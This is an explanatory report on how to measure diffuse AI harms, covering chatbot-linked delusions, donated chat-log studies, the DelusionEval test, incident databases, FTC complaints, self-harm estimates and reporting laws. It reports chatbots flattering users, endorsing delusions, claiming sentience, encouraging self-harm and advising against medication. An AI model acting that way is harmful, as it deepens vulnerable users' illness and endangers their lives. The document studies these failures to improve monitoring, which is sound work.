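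The raters found that chatbots validated beliefs in 38% of first-hand reports and 26% of second-hand ones. Validation was probably more common than these figures suggest, because the relatives' form had no question about what the chatbot said. It also had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the combined figure of 32% for previous mental illness is too low. Among people who reported for themselves, 55% mentioned an earlier diagnosis. It is therefore hard to tell from the combined figures how often a chatbot was linked to a first illness and how often to the worsening of an old one.

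Only 86 reports gave a date for when the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI released its flattering update and ChatGPT began to remember earlier conversations. But the form opened in August, people were most likely to report recent harm, and the number of users was growing. The dates are therefore weak evidence that either change caused harm.

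### How well the raters agreed

Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two raters agree than they would by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The raters initially agreed about delusions in 70.8% of reports and disagreed on about 54, so the count of 102 depends considerably on the third rater's judgment. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Theirs was 0.52, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 39% of reports. Short accounts written months later often did not reveal how firmly someone had held a belief, or whether they had ever tested it.

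| | Initial agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 100% | 1.00 |
| Loss of sleep | 93.5% | 0.80 |
| Admission to hospital | 89.2% | 0.74 |
| Delusions | 70.8% | 0.52 |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 73.5% | 0.52 |
| First episode of a mental illness | 74.1% | 0.35 |
| Harm to others | 93.5% | 0.27 |

Harm to others had a low kappa despite high agreement because it was rare. Two raters who marked almost every report "not mentioned" would agree most of the time, even if they identified different cases. For the more common features, agreement was best on concrete events. A monitor could therefore get more consistent data by asking about sleepless nights or hospital stays than by asking raters to infer a diagnosis from a story.

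### What relatives add

People who can no longer recognize that they are ill, which clinicians call a loss of insight, may regard the chatbot as a friend or a source of revelation and have no reason to report it. People can therefore become less likely to report harm as it gets worse. Vaccine reports showed the opposite pattern, since people were far more likely to report a hospital stay than a headache.

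Suppose chatbots harm 1,000 people, 600 of whom lose insight, meaning they don't recognize the problem. If 5% of the other 400 report it and none of the 600 do, a form open only to users receives 20 reports, none from people who have lost insight. If relatives report 5% of all the cases, they send 50 reports, 30 of them about people who have lost insight. Relatives can also report during an episode, and only other people can report a user's death.

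The two kinds of report gave quite different pictures.

| Share of reports | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Compulsive use of the chatbot | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |

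Relatives mostly described what they could see, such as withdrawal from the family, while users knew more about what the chatbot had written. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who don't recognize their delusions underreport them, and that relatives may report more severe or conspicuous cases. Hospital admissions were about equally common in relatives' and users' reports, so greater severity is unlikely to explain all of the differences between them.

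The questions may explain some of these gaps. The relatives' form includes direct questions about isolation and belief in a conscious AI, two of the features with large gaps. It also includes "What is your gender?" among questions about the affected person, so a relative could reasonably give either their own gender or the affected person's.

Reports from relatives miss people who have nobody close enough to notice a problem, including some of the most isolated users. Relatives may also blame the chatbot for troubles that had other causes. Divorce appeared in 11 second-hand reports and loss of child custody in five, but neither appeared in any first-hand report. A spouse in a custody dispute may accurately describe months of strange behavior, but has reasons to blame it on the chatbot or to see the chatbot use as a symptom of an older problem. A monitor should therefore accept reports from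 relatives but count them separately, and try to match them with first-hand reports so that one illness isn't counted twice.

### Donated conversations

Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote, which a web form cannot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is based on the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. Some uploaded their logs through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others donated them through the Human Line Project, which had identifying details removed first. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

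The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for behavior by the user or the chatbot, such as expressing romantic interest or claiming to be sentient. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored every message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each code, and the researchers set a minimum score for counting a match. They checked 560 of these decisions by hand. Agreement between the model and the majority of human raters, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.57, not far below the 0.61 among the raters themselves.

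Agreement varied widely between codes. The kappa between the model and humans was only 0.08 for claims by the chatbot that it had abilities it lacked. The model also produced many false positives for rare and serious codes. Two researchers read all 133 user messages that the model had marked as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed 82. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages it had marked as suicidal.

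More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained flattery or excessive agreement. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

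The logs are a partial check on the web form. They confirm that chatbots do validate delusions, sometimes for thousands of messages, as many of the reports describe. Journalists had investigated and corroborated events in some participants' lives before referring them to the researchers, and separate interviews with many of the participants also agreed with their logs. But journalists tend to choose striking cases that they can document, so this is little evidence of how accurate an ordinary report is. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often the same chatbot behavior leaves people unharmed.

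It is also hard to tell from the logs whether the chatbot led the user or the user led the chatbot. Conversations continued more than twice as long, on average, after messages with romantic content. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked longer and expressed more affection.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examined the order of messages in logs collected through the same channels from 19 people. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. The researchers built a statistical model that predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from what both sides have already written, with each message's influence fading over time. The model fitted the data much better when it allowed chatbot messages to influence the user.

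In that model, users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages took about 2.5 turns to halve, and once the chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

This is better evidence of mutual influence than a few alarming excerpts, but it does not prove that chatbots cause delusions. A developing manic episode, for example, could make a user's messages more delusional over several days while the chatbot merely followed the user's lead. Mehta and colleagues could not compare these conversations with similar ones in which the chatbot disagreed. A controlled experiment could make that comparison, but it would require provoking delusions, which they consider unethical.

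### How many cases would occur anyway

Some people develop psychosis every year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions, hallucinations or disorganized thinking. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combined the available studies and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7).

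ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users by early 2026. The formula that vaccine agencies use for expected cases gives:

900,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 240,000 new cases a year

Even if chatbots had no effect, about 118,000 ChatGPT users would have developed psychosis during the six months covered by the Human Line Project's data. Many would probably have talked to ChatGPT about their delusions, since people have built new technology into delusions for at least a century. If one in 1,160 of the 118,000 cases had led somebody to blame the chatbot and fill in the group's form, the group would have received its 102 reports of delusions.

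The 102 reports would also be consistent with a serious effect. If chatbots had caused 20,000 additional cases in those six months and 0.5% of them had led to a report, the form would have received 100 reports. The count therefore does not show how common the harm is.

The figure of 240,000 depends on several assumptions:

- ChatGPT had an average of 900 million users throughout the year. It does not matter if some left and others replaced them.
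- Users have the same risk as the people in the studies, who were aged 18 to 64. If users are younger on average, the expected number is probably higher, because young adults have a higher risk.
- The pooled rate applies worldwide, although 79% of the studies Jongsma and colleagues reviewed came from Europe and their results varied widely. Studies based on population registers also found higher rates of several disorders than studies that counted people arriving at clinics.
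- The reports and the studies describe the same illness. The studies counted diagnoses, whereas the raters of the web form counted apparent delusions and found hallucinations in only 6 of 185 reports. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that some researchers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions" to "AI psychosis" because most cases involve delusions without other psychotic symptoms.

Halving or doubling the estimate would not change the conclusion, since the expected cases would still outnumber the reports by several hundred to one. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania cannot reveal an excess either, because it includes people who were already ill. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a fuller account of the Vanderbilt search, describes its figure of 0.013% as converging with OpenAI's. But the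 two percentages measure different things, because Vanderbilt's covers patients over more than three years and OpenAI's covers users in a single week.

To find out whether heavy chatbot users develop psychosis more often, researchers would have to compare their rate of new cases with the rate in people who use chatbots little or not at all. They would need to measure use before the first symptoms, because somebody who is becoming ill may stop sleeping and talk to a chatbot all night. They would also have to account for other differences between the groups, such as age, drug use and earlier mental illness.

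If heavy use raised the risk by half, such a study would need about 300,000 people in each group, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For an increase of 10%, it would need about 6.2 million in each group. Among 50,000 volunteers, researchers would expect only about 13 new cases a year from all causes. Health records linked to records of chatbot use are therefore much better suited to this question than a volunteer survey. A volunteer monitor might still detect more common problems, such as lost sleep or growing isolation, if it also surveyed people who use chatbots very little.

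### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, is another passive source of reports. According to Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, the FTC received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in a year. Many were about ordinary matters, such as canceled subscriptions or bad advice on feeding a puppy, but others described delusions and distress. A woman in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication. She complained to the FTC partly because she could not find a telephone number for OpenAI.

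The Human Line Project's form received more than twice as many responses in half the time, although it asked only about mental health. It also accepted reports from other countries, and news coverage had probably made more people aware of the problem by then. Still, the difference suggests the number of reports depends heavily on whether people can find a place to report that seems meant for them.

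The complaints are also difficult to classify. One person in North Carolina accused OpenAI of stealing more than 240 inventions and a "soulprint". A clerk going by the complaint's wording would file it under intellectual property, but a clinician might want to ask about the person's health. Other people cited confessions from ChatGPT, such as that its makers had programmed it to deceive users. A chatbot can produce such a confession when a user presses for one, so reviewers should treat it as part of the conversation and not as evidence about the company.

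Fixing one problem with a chatbot can lead to reports of another. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints against AI companies, including one from a user who reported uncontrollable shaking and an inability to eat after OpenAI removed GPT-4o. An increase in complaints after a model is withdrawn could reflect the loss of a companion, and monitors would need to record such complaints separately from reports of harm by the new model.

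The FTC does not reply to each complaint. It uses complaints to decide what to investigate and to warn the public about trends, but its spokesperson did not tell FedScoop whether it was using them to investigate any particular AI service. Neither outlet could verify the accounts because officials had removed the names. In September 2025, the agency opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency asked Alphabet, Meta, Snap, OpenAI, xAI and Character Technologies what they had done to evaluate safety. Such an inquiry could also obtain usage figures, which the complaints lack.

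### From reports to a test of chatbots

Researchers have learned from the reports and logs what to look for. Clinicians and monitors can now ask about specific signs, such as a belief that the chatbot is conscious, a sense of a special mission, very long sessions and lost sleep. Developers can search for chatbot behavior that accompanies these signs, including claims of sentience and of a unique bond with the user.

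Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) also turned the donated logs into a test, *DelusionEval*. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, usually about 20 messages long, from 18 people. They give a chatbot the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and ask it to write the next reply. Another language model checks the reply for 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. The test then moves to the user's next message, keeping the original reply in the conversation instead of the new one.

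| Share of replies | Delusional behavior | Discouraging harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 63.2% |

These results suggest real progress, but comparing newer models with the original figure exaggerates it, because the researchers had chosen stretches in which the chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, delusional behavior appeared in 50.3% of its replies, even though it had written most of the original ones. That rate is a fairer baseline for newer models. Progress was also uneven across companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%, worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 56.0%.

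Longer conversations made some chatbot behavior worse. After a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0% of replies failed to discourage self-harm, and adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation raised this to 41.1%. The increase fits the web form responses, in which people who gave a figure had used the chatbot for a median of 12 months. It also means that a test with short prompts can make a chatbot look safer than it is.

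The test shares some limits with the reports behind it. Its 18 people cannot represent every kind of psychological harm, and one contributed 99 of the selected stretches while another contributed three. The test also leaves out the memory features and hidden instructions of real products, which may be why GPT-4o behaved better in the rerun than in the original conversations. Because the user's next message stays the same whatever the chatbot replies, the test cannot show whether a better reply would have led the person away from the delusion.

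## AI incident databases checked against official and company data

The Human Line Project invites people to report harm, but the two best-known public collections of AI failures and harms rely mostly on the news. Volunteers submit articles to one of them, the AI Incident Database (AIID). The other is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. In 2026, one group of researchers checked the AIID against California's official collision records for self-driving cars. Another group used OpenAI's published figures to estimate a harm that the news seldom covers.

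### How a harm gets into a database

Anyone can send the AIID an article, and its editors decide whether the article describes an incident. The OECD monitor starts with articles that a news intelligence platform has grouped by event. A language model then labels each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated news.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
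|---|---|---|
| Who finds cases | Volunteers | A news intelligence platform |
| Who decides what counts | Human editors | A language model |
| Entries in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Typical counting problem | Several events under one title | One event under several titles |

Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors sent 84% of the AIID's 5,866 submissions. Most contributors had come across an article and passed it on, so the number of recorded incidents could fall because a few busy volunteers lost interest. The OECD monitor may count articles about the same event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart, so a death, a lawsuit three months later and a settlement the next year could become three incidents.

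A harm has to pass six steps to enter either database. Somebody must be able to detect it, recognize that AI was involved and make a record. The record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. The chances multiply, so if a fatal crash has a 90% chance of passing each step, it has a 53% chance of entering the database. A harm with a 30% chance at each step has a chance of less than one in 1,000.

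Sudden, dramatic events are easier to document. When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, police record the death, the cause is fairly clear, and reporters arrive the same day. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalizes people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can see the pattern or afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender may replace the model before anyone has identified the problem.

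### News reports and California's collision records

Self-driving cars are one of the few uses of AI with good official data. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked the AIID against these records in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. Sean McGregor, who founded the AIID, co-wrote the paper, which makes its unflattering results more credible.

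| | AIID | California records |
|---|---|---|
| Most incidents or collisions in a month | 4 | 22 |
| Months with none | 54% | 0% |
| Lasting changes in level | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |

The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123 over 85 months. News coverage often lags behind events, so the researchers also shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction. The correlation rose to 0.199 with a two-month lag but was still not statistically significant.

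They then sorted each month into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The phase depended on how far the month's count was from the average and whether counts were rising. The two sources agreed on the phase in 15.3% of months. The sources would have agreed in 9.7% of months by chance, so kappa was only 0.062.

Much of this disagreement was inevitable. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, but California had collisions in all of them, so those months could not match. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times (33%), which is somewhat better than the roughly 21% expected by chance but still poor.

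An algorithm that looks for lasting changes in level found five in the official record, only two of which appeared in the AIID. It also found one in the AIID, in October 2022, that was not in the official record. The two sources could even move in opposite directions. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its operations. Cruise's collisions then fell to nearly zero, but the average number of AIID incidents rose over the next six months because the story had attracted so much coverage. The rise was too small to be statistically significant, but the AIID did not show the drop in collisions.

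The comparison may make the AIID look worse than it is, because the two sources covered different incidents. The AIID series included incidents outside California and incidents with Teslas under human supervision, while the official record covered only test vehicles in California. A fairer test would have used only the AIID incidents that belonged in the official record, though there would have been very few.

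Second, small counts limit how high a correlation can be. If California averaged 9 collisions a month with a standard deviation of 5, and newspapers covered one in 11 of them at random, the correlation between coverage and collisions would be only about 0.45. A correlation of 0.123 is well below that, but part of its shortfall from 1 is due to small counts rather than journalists' preferences.

The period is also unclear, because Abraham and colleagues give it as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85. The agreement is so weak that the error probably does not affect the conclusion, but the exact figures need checking before anyone reuses them.

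### Collisions per mile

Even a perfect count of collisions would not show whether the cars were becoming safer, because the companies were also driving more. California's records supply the mileage, which is the measure of exposure needed to calculate a rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, the companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles.

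The number of AIID incidents stayed about level over those four years, while incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues infer that the growth in driving, rather than any increase in danger, explains the number of incidents. This is plausible, but the decline in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and the calculation divides incidents from several states by miles driven in only one.

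National data are clearer. Mengesha and colleagues used the crash reports that the US road safety regulator requires from operators of self-driving cars. The regulator received 537 reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so reports per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. The mileage comes from the industry, and the 2025 figure is partly an extrapolation, but the rate still fell unless that figure is more than 70% too high.

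### The case for expert panels

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models cannot determine a harm's phase from news reports alone. They propose that expert panels decide the phase by combining the models' results with what they know about how companies use the technology. Health agencies did something similar during the COVID-19 pandemic when they declared phases of the epidemic from incomplete data.

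To show how this might work, the researchers worked through the self-driving case themselves, leaving out Teslas and focusing on California. They assumed companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so any increase in incidents comes from more driving. They then looked in the incident reports for signs that companies were expanding or pulling back, and picked out Waymo's first reported collision in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022 that marked the company's expansion, and Cruise's departure after October 2023.

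The researchers consider this a success because it identified two of the most important changes in the official record. But it was an illustration, and nobody has yet tested such a panel. The researchers had already analyzed the official record when they made their choices. The nearest official changes, in December 2021 and August 2023, came six and two months before the Cruise events, and the researchers stated no rule for how close a match had to be. A proper test would give the news reports to experts who had not seen the official data, ask them to date the changes, and compare their answers with those of people who had only the statistical results.

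The assumption that products do not get more dangerous is also a serious limitation. It may be reasonable for robotaxis, but the flattering GPT-4o update and the three Claude faults of 2025 did make those products worse. A panel that attributes every increase to greater use cannot detect such changes.

The researchers had no official data on deepfakes. They analyzed 296 incidents, adjusting for media attention and for the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They found a lasting increase starting in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The result held when they varied their model's settings, but the popularity of a few programs on GitHub may still be a poor measure of how many people make deepfakes.

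Such declarations can spread quickly. In early 2026, the AIID's blog described deepfake fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the public wants such judgments, and as a reason to make them more carefully.

### A precise question about chatbots and self-harm

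Mengesha and colleagues first define what to count, much as an epidemiologist begins with a case definition. Their template has four parts: subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe.

| Part | Question about self-harm |
|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and AI chatbots |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them |
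| Timeframe | A calendar year (2024 compared with 2025) |

The subject and opportunity together define the exposure, and the risk event defines a case. A question about teenagers who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot would have far fewer cases than this one, and a larger share of them would have reached the news.

The researchers first searched the databases for cases. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one person remained for 2024 and four for 2025.

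The AI Incident Database (AIID) had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of these cases came from two entries that described patterns rather than individual events. One concerned OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The apparent increase from two cases to at least 10,000 was therefore largely due to OpenAI's decision to publish that figure.

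The main estimate does not use the databases. It starts with ChatGPT's weekly users, takes the 18% who live in the United States, and scales up to include other chatbots using each company's share of web traffic. It then applies OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to estimate the number of relevant conversations. Finally, it multiplies by the share of bad responses, which the researchers derived from OpenAI's tests and put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The first and last months work out roughly as follows.

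| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US weekly users of all chatbots | 34 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations a week (0.15%) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 8% |
| Harmful conversations a week | 31,000 | 29,000 |

Weekly figures like these underlie the annual totals. Relevant conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million a year and harmful ones rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share that were harmful fell from 60% to about 33%.

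On these assumptions, harmful conversations rose to about 150,000 a week by July 2025, because the number of users kept growing and the responses did not improve, and then fell by about 80% by December. The estimate implies that the problem was about as large at the end of 2025 as in January 2024, but the increase in the yearly total from 2.4 million to 4 million makes it look as if the problem was still growing. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period.

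### What "Mitigating" at 58.6% means

The method labels each question by whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling. When exposure is rising, the question is "Escalating" if harm per exposure is also rising and "Mitigating" if it is falling. When exposure is falling, the question is "Concentrating" if harm per exposure is rising and "Receding" if it is falling too. If the evidence is too weak, the question is "Unclassifiable".

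To allow for error, the researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values from these ranges. With these inputs, harm per conversation fell in about 82% of draws, rose in about 14%, and was too close to call in the rest.

The published 58.6% is lower because the method makes a further adjustment. It subtracts the smaller percentage from the larger, which leaves about 69%, and divides this between "Mitigating" and "Escalating" in proportion to their draws. The remainder, 31.6% in the published result, goes to "Unclassifiable". The adjustment is sensibly cautious, but it means that 58.6% is not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation, which is above 80% if the assumed ranges are right.

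The ranges are rough judgments, and they are too narrow given the sources. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that its tests use conversations chosen to provoke failures, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Real responses were probably bad much less than 60% of the time. If they were bad a tenth as often in both years, there were 240,000 and 400,000 harmful conversations, far outside the assumed range. Harm per conversation would still have fallen by the same proportion, so a constant error would not change the trend.

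It is less clear whether the error stayed constant. A drop from 60% to 8% in bad responses is an 87% reduction. But when clinicians compared OpenAI's October model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found only 52% fewer undesired answers. A 52% reduction would have lowered the rate from 60% to about 29%. The two figures come from different tests, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which is closer to what users experienced.

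The estimate also assumes that every other company improved as much as OpenAI did, and at the same time. By late 2025, other companies had about 40% of the web traffic. As of May 2026, Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, the largest competitor. Companion apps such as Character.AI have fewer users, but they are popular with teenagers, and their chatbots tend to agree with users.

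The table gives approximate results for 2025 under other assumptions about the months from August onward, using the same method and the same 12 million conversations.

| Assumption | Bad responses | Harmful conversations | Weight on "Mitigating" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 33% | 4.0 million | 59% |
| Other companies did not improve | 44% | 5.2 million | 30% |
| Every company improved by 52% | 43% | 5.1 million | 32% |
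| OpenAI improved by 52%, others did not | 49% | 5.9 million | 17% |

Harm per conversation falls in every row, so the direction is fairly robust. But the label changes in the last three rows, where "Unclassifiable" has more weight than "Mitigating". A reasonable change to one assumption was enough to cause this, though a reader who saw only the label could easily think the evidence had changed completely.

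The same method could not label three other harms: data breaches at large financial firms caused by AI-enabled attacks, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams. For the arrests, Mengesha and colleagues had a few documented cases a year and no count of how often state and local police use facial recognition. For the scams, they cite research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a public agency or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organization. The method worked for self-harm and self-driving cars because a company or a regulator had already published usable numbers.

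### How firm the 0.15% is

OpenAI's 0.15% figure comes from software that looks for signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company says that finding a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false positives. Suppose that 0.10% of users have such conversations, and the software finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. An uncorrected count of flagged users would be about 0.15%, nearly half of them false positives. If an update then cut the false flags to 0.04%, the count would fall to 0.12% without any change in users. OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be comparable with this one.

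An error in the 0.15% figure changes the estimated number of conversations but cancels out of the estimated harm per conversation. Errors in grading the responses do not cancel out. The grading is uncertain, since clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable in only 71% to 77% of cases.

No earlier figure exists to show whether the 0.15% was typical. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that while disturbing conversations spread, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots during 2024 and 2025, exposure grew by more than the estimate's threefold increase.

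### What outsiders can check

OpenAI published more figures in 2026, but they do not fill these gaps. It reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant in tests of a feature that gives ChatGPT safety-related context from earlier conversations. This could mean that the share of safe responses rose by 39%, in which case it was at most 72% before, or that unsafe responses fell by 39%, in which case the earlier share of safe responses could have been almost anything. Under either reading, the number of people affected is still unknown.

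In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that average and says that less than 2% of teenagers used it for more than three hours without a break. Both figures help measure exposure, but the second is more useful for diffuse harm because an average can hide a small group of very heavy users. However, they measure only time, and a short conversation about suicide can be more dangerous than three hours of homework.

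On the same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, published a test of the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI had launched in August. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers sent more than 4,000 prompts from teen accounts before the launch and repeated them afterward. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to help in more than a quarter of the cases that warranted it. Testers also linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The parent accounts received no alerts, which came only for teen accounts with weeks of such conversations.

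OpenAI objected that linking accounts can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. According to Geo News, Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alerts. The sample was also small. If 13 accounts produce no alerts, the true alert rate could still be as high as 21%. The test is good evidence that alerts can fail but weak evidence of how often they fail for real families. The institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* had asked OpenAI in August how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took and how often the system missed a case.

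Outsiders can therefore measure how a chatbot responds to conversations they have written, but they can't count how many real users have such conversations. A developer can do both. OpenAI has described using AI models to look for bad behavior across millions of conversations, including problems that users did not seem to notice. Such a search could reveal a diffuse harm. To check the results, independent reviewers would need random samples of both the conversations the software flagged and those it didn't. Without the unflagged sample, they could find false alarms but not missed cases.

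Reviewing conversations by hand cannot replace such software. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

### What the law requires companies to report

We have good data on self-driving cars because regulators required it. As of May 2026, the laws that apply to AI assistants required much less, according to a review by Mengesha and colleagues.

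| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Much the same as in California |

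None of these laws requires the reports to be made public. In the EU, reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports about general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, and no one is required to combine them. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents.

These duties hardly cover diffuse harm. All three laws require reports of incidents, and a slight increase in isolation among millions of users is not an incident. It also falls far below the thresholds in California and New York. The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, and a death linked to a chatbot might qualify, but Mengesha and colleagues argue that the definition still omits many harms that most people would consider serious.

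The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how their products perform after release, and the code of practice for general-purpose models contains a similar commitment. Neither specifies how to analyze the data, so a company could apparently comply by counting complaints without working out how many people had been exposed to the harm.

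## Mozilla's volunteers and YouTube's recommendations

Outsiders can sometimes measure exposure without a company's help. In 2020, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, released RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching and also counted the videos they watched. A later version, which also didn't need YouTube's cooperation, ran a randomized experiment on the site's recommendations. Both versions relied on volunteers, as a public monitor of AI assistants would.

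### A count that ran in the background

Volunteers who regretted watching a video clicked an icon in their browser and filled in a form. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), each report included the video's title, link and view count, and how the volunteer had reached it, such as through a search or a recommendation. Volunteers could also add a category, a comment, a severity rating and a "trail" of up to five YouTube pages they had opened in the previous five hours.

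The extension automatically recorded each volunteer's country and how many videos they watched, but not which ones. The counts came from all 37,380 people who installed it, including the 96% who never reported anything. The total number of videos watched was the denominator for a rate of reported regrets.

This denominator is weaker than the one in an influenza cohort. An influenza volunteer who ticks "no symptoms" has considered the question, but a silent RegretsReporter volunteer may have regretted nothing or forgotten about the extension. Mozilla therefore stopped counting a volunteer's viewing after 56 days without a report. If somebody watched 50 videos a week for 20 weeks and reported none, only the first 400 of the 1,000 videos counted. The cutoff is reasonable, because 91% of those who ever reported a video did so within 56 days of installing the extension. But it discards viewing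 by people who had nothing to regret, which raises the measured rate.

A few enthusiasts can also distort such a count. Two volunteers together filed 340 reports, while the average person who reported anything filed about two. Mozilla excluded these two volunteers from its analysis.

### Were recommendations to blame?

Between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 volunteers filed 3,362 reports of videos they regretted watching, and YouTube had recommended 71% of those videos. The journalist Casey Newton objected that recommendations account for most viewing on YouTube and so should account for most regrets (Tubefilter, 2021). A YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations drove at least 70% of viewing time, almost the same share.

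The automatic counts allow a better comparison.

| | Regrets per 10,000 videos watched |
|---|---|
| Videos reached by search | 9.6 |
| Videos reached by recommendation | 13.9 |
| Countries where English is the main language | 11.0 |
| Countries with another main language | 17.5 |

Volunteers were about 45% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for (Mozilla gives 40%). Hackett notes in *YouTube video recommendations stir regrets, Mozilla finds* (2021) that this is unsurprising, because people who search have already chosen a subject.

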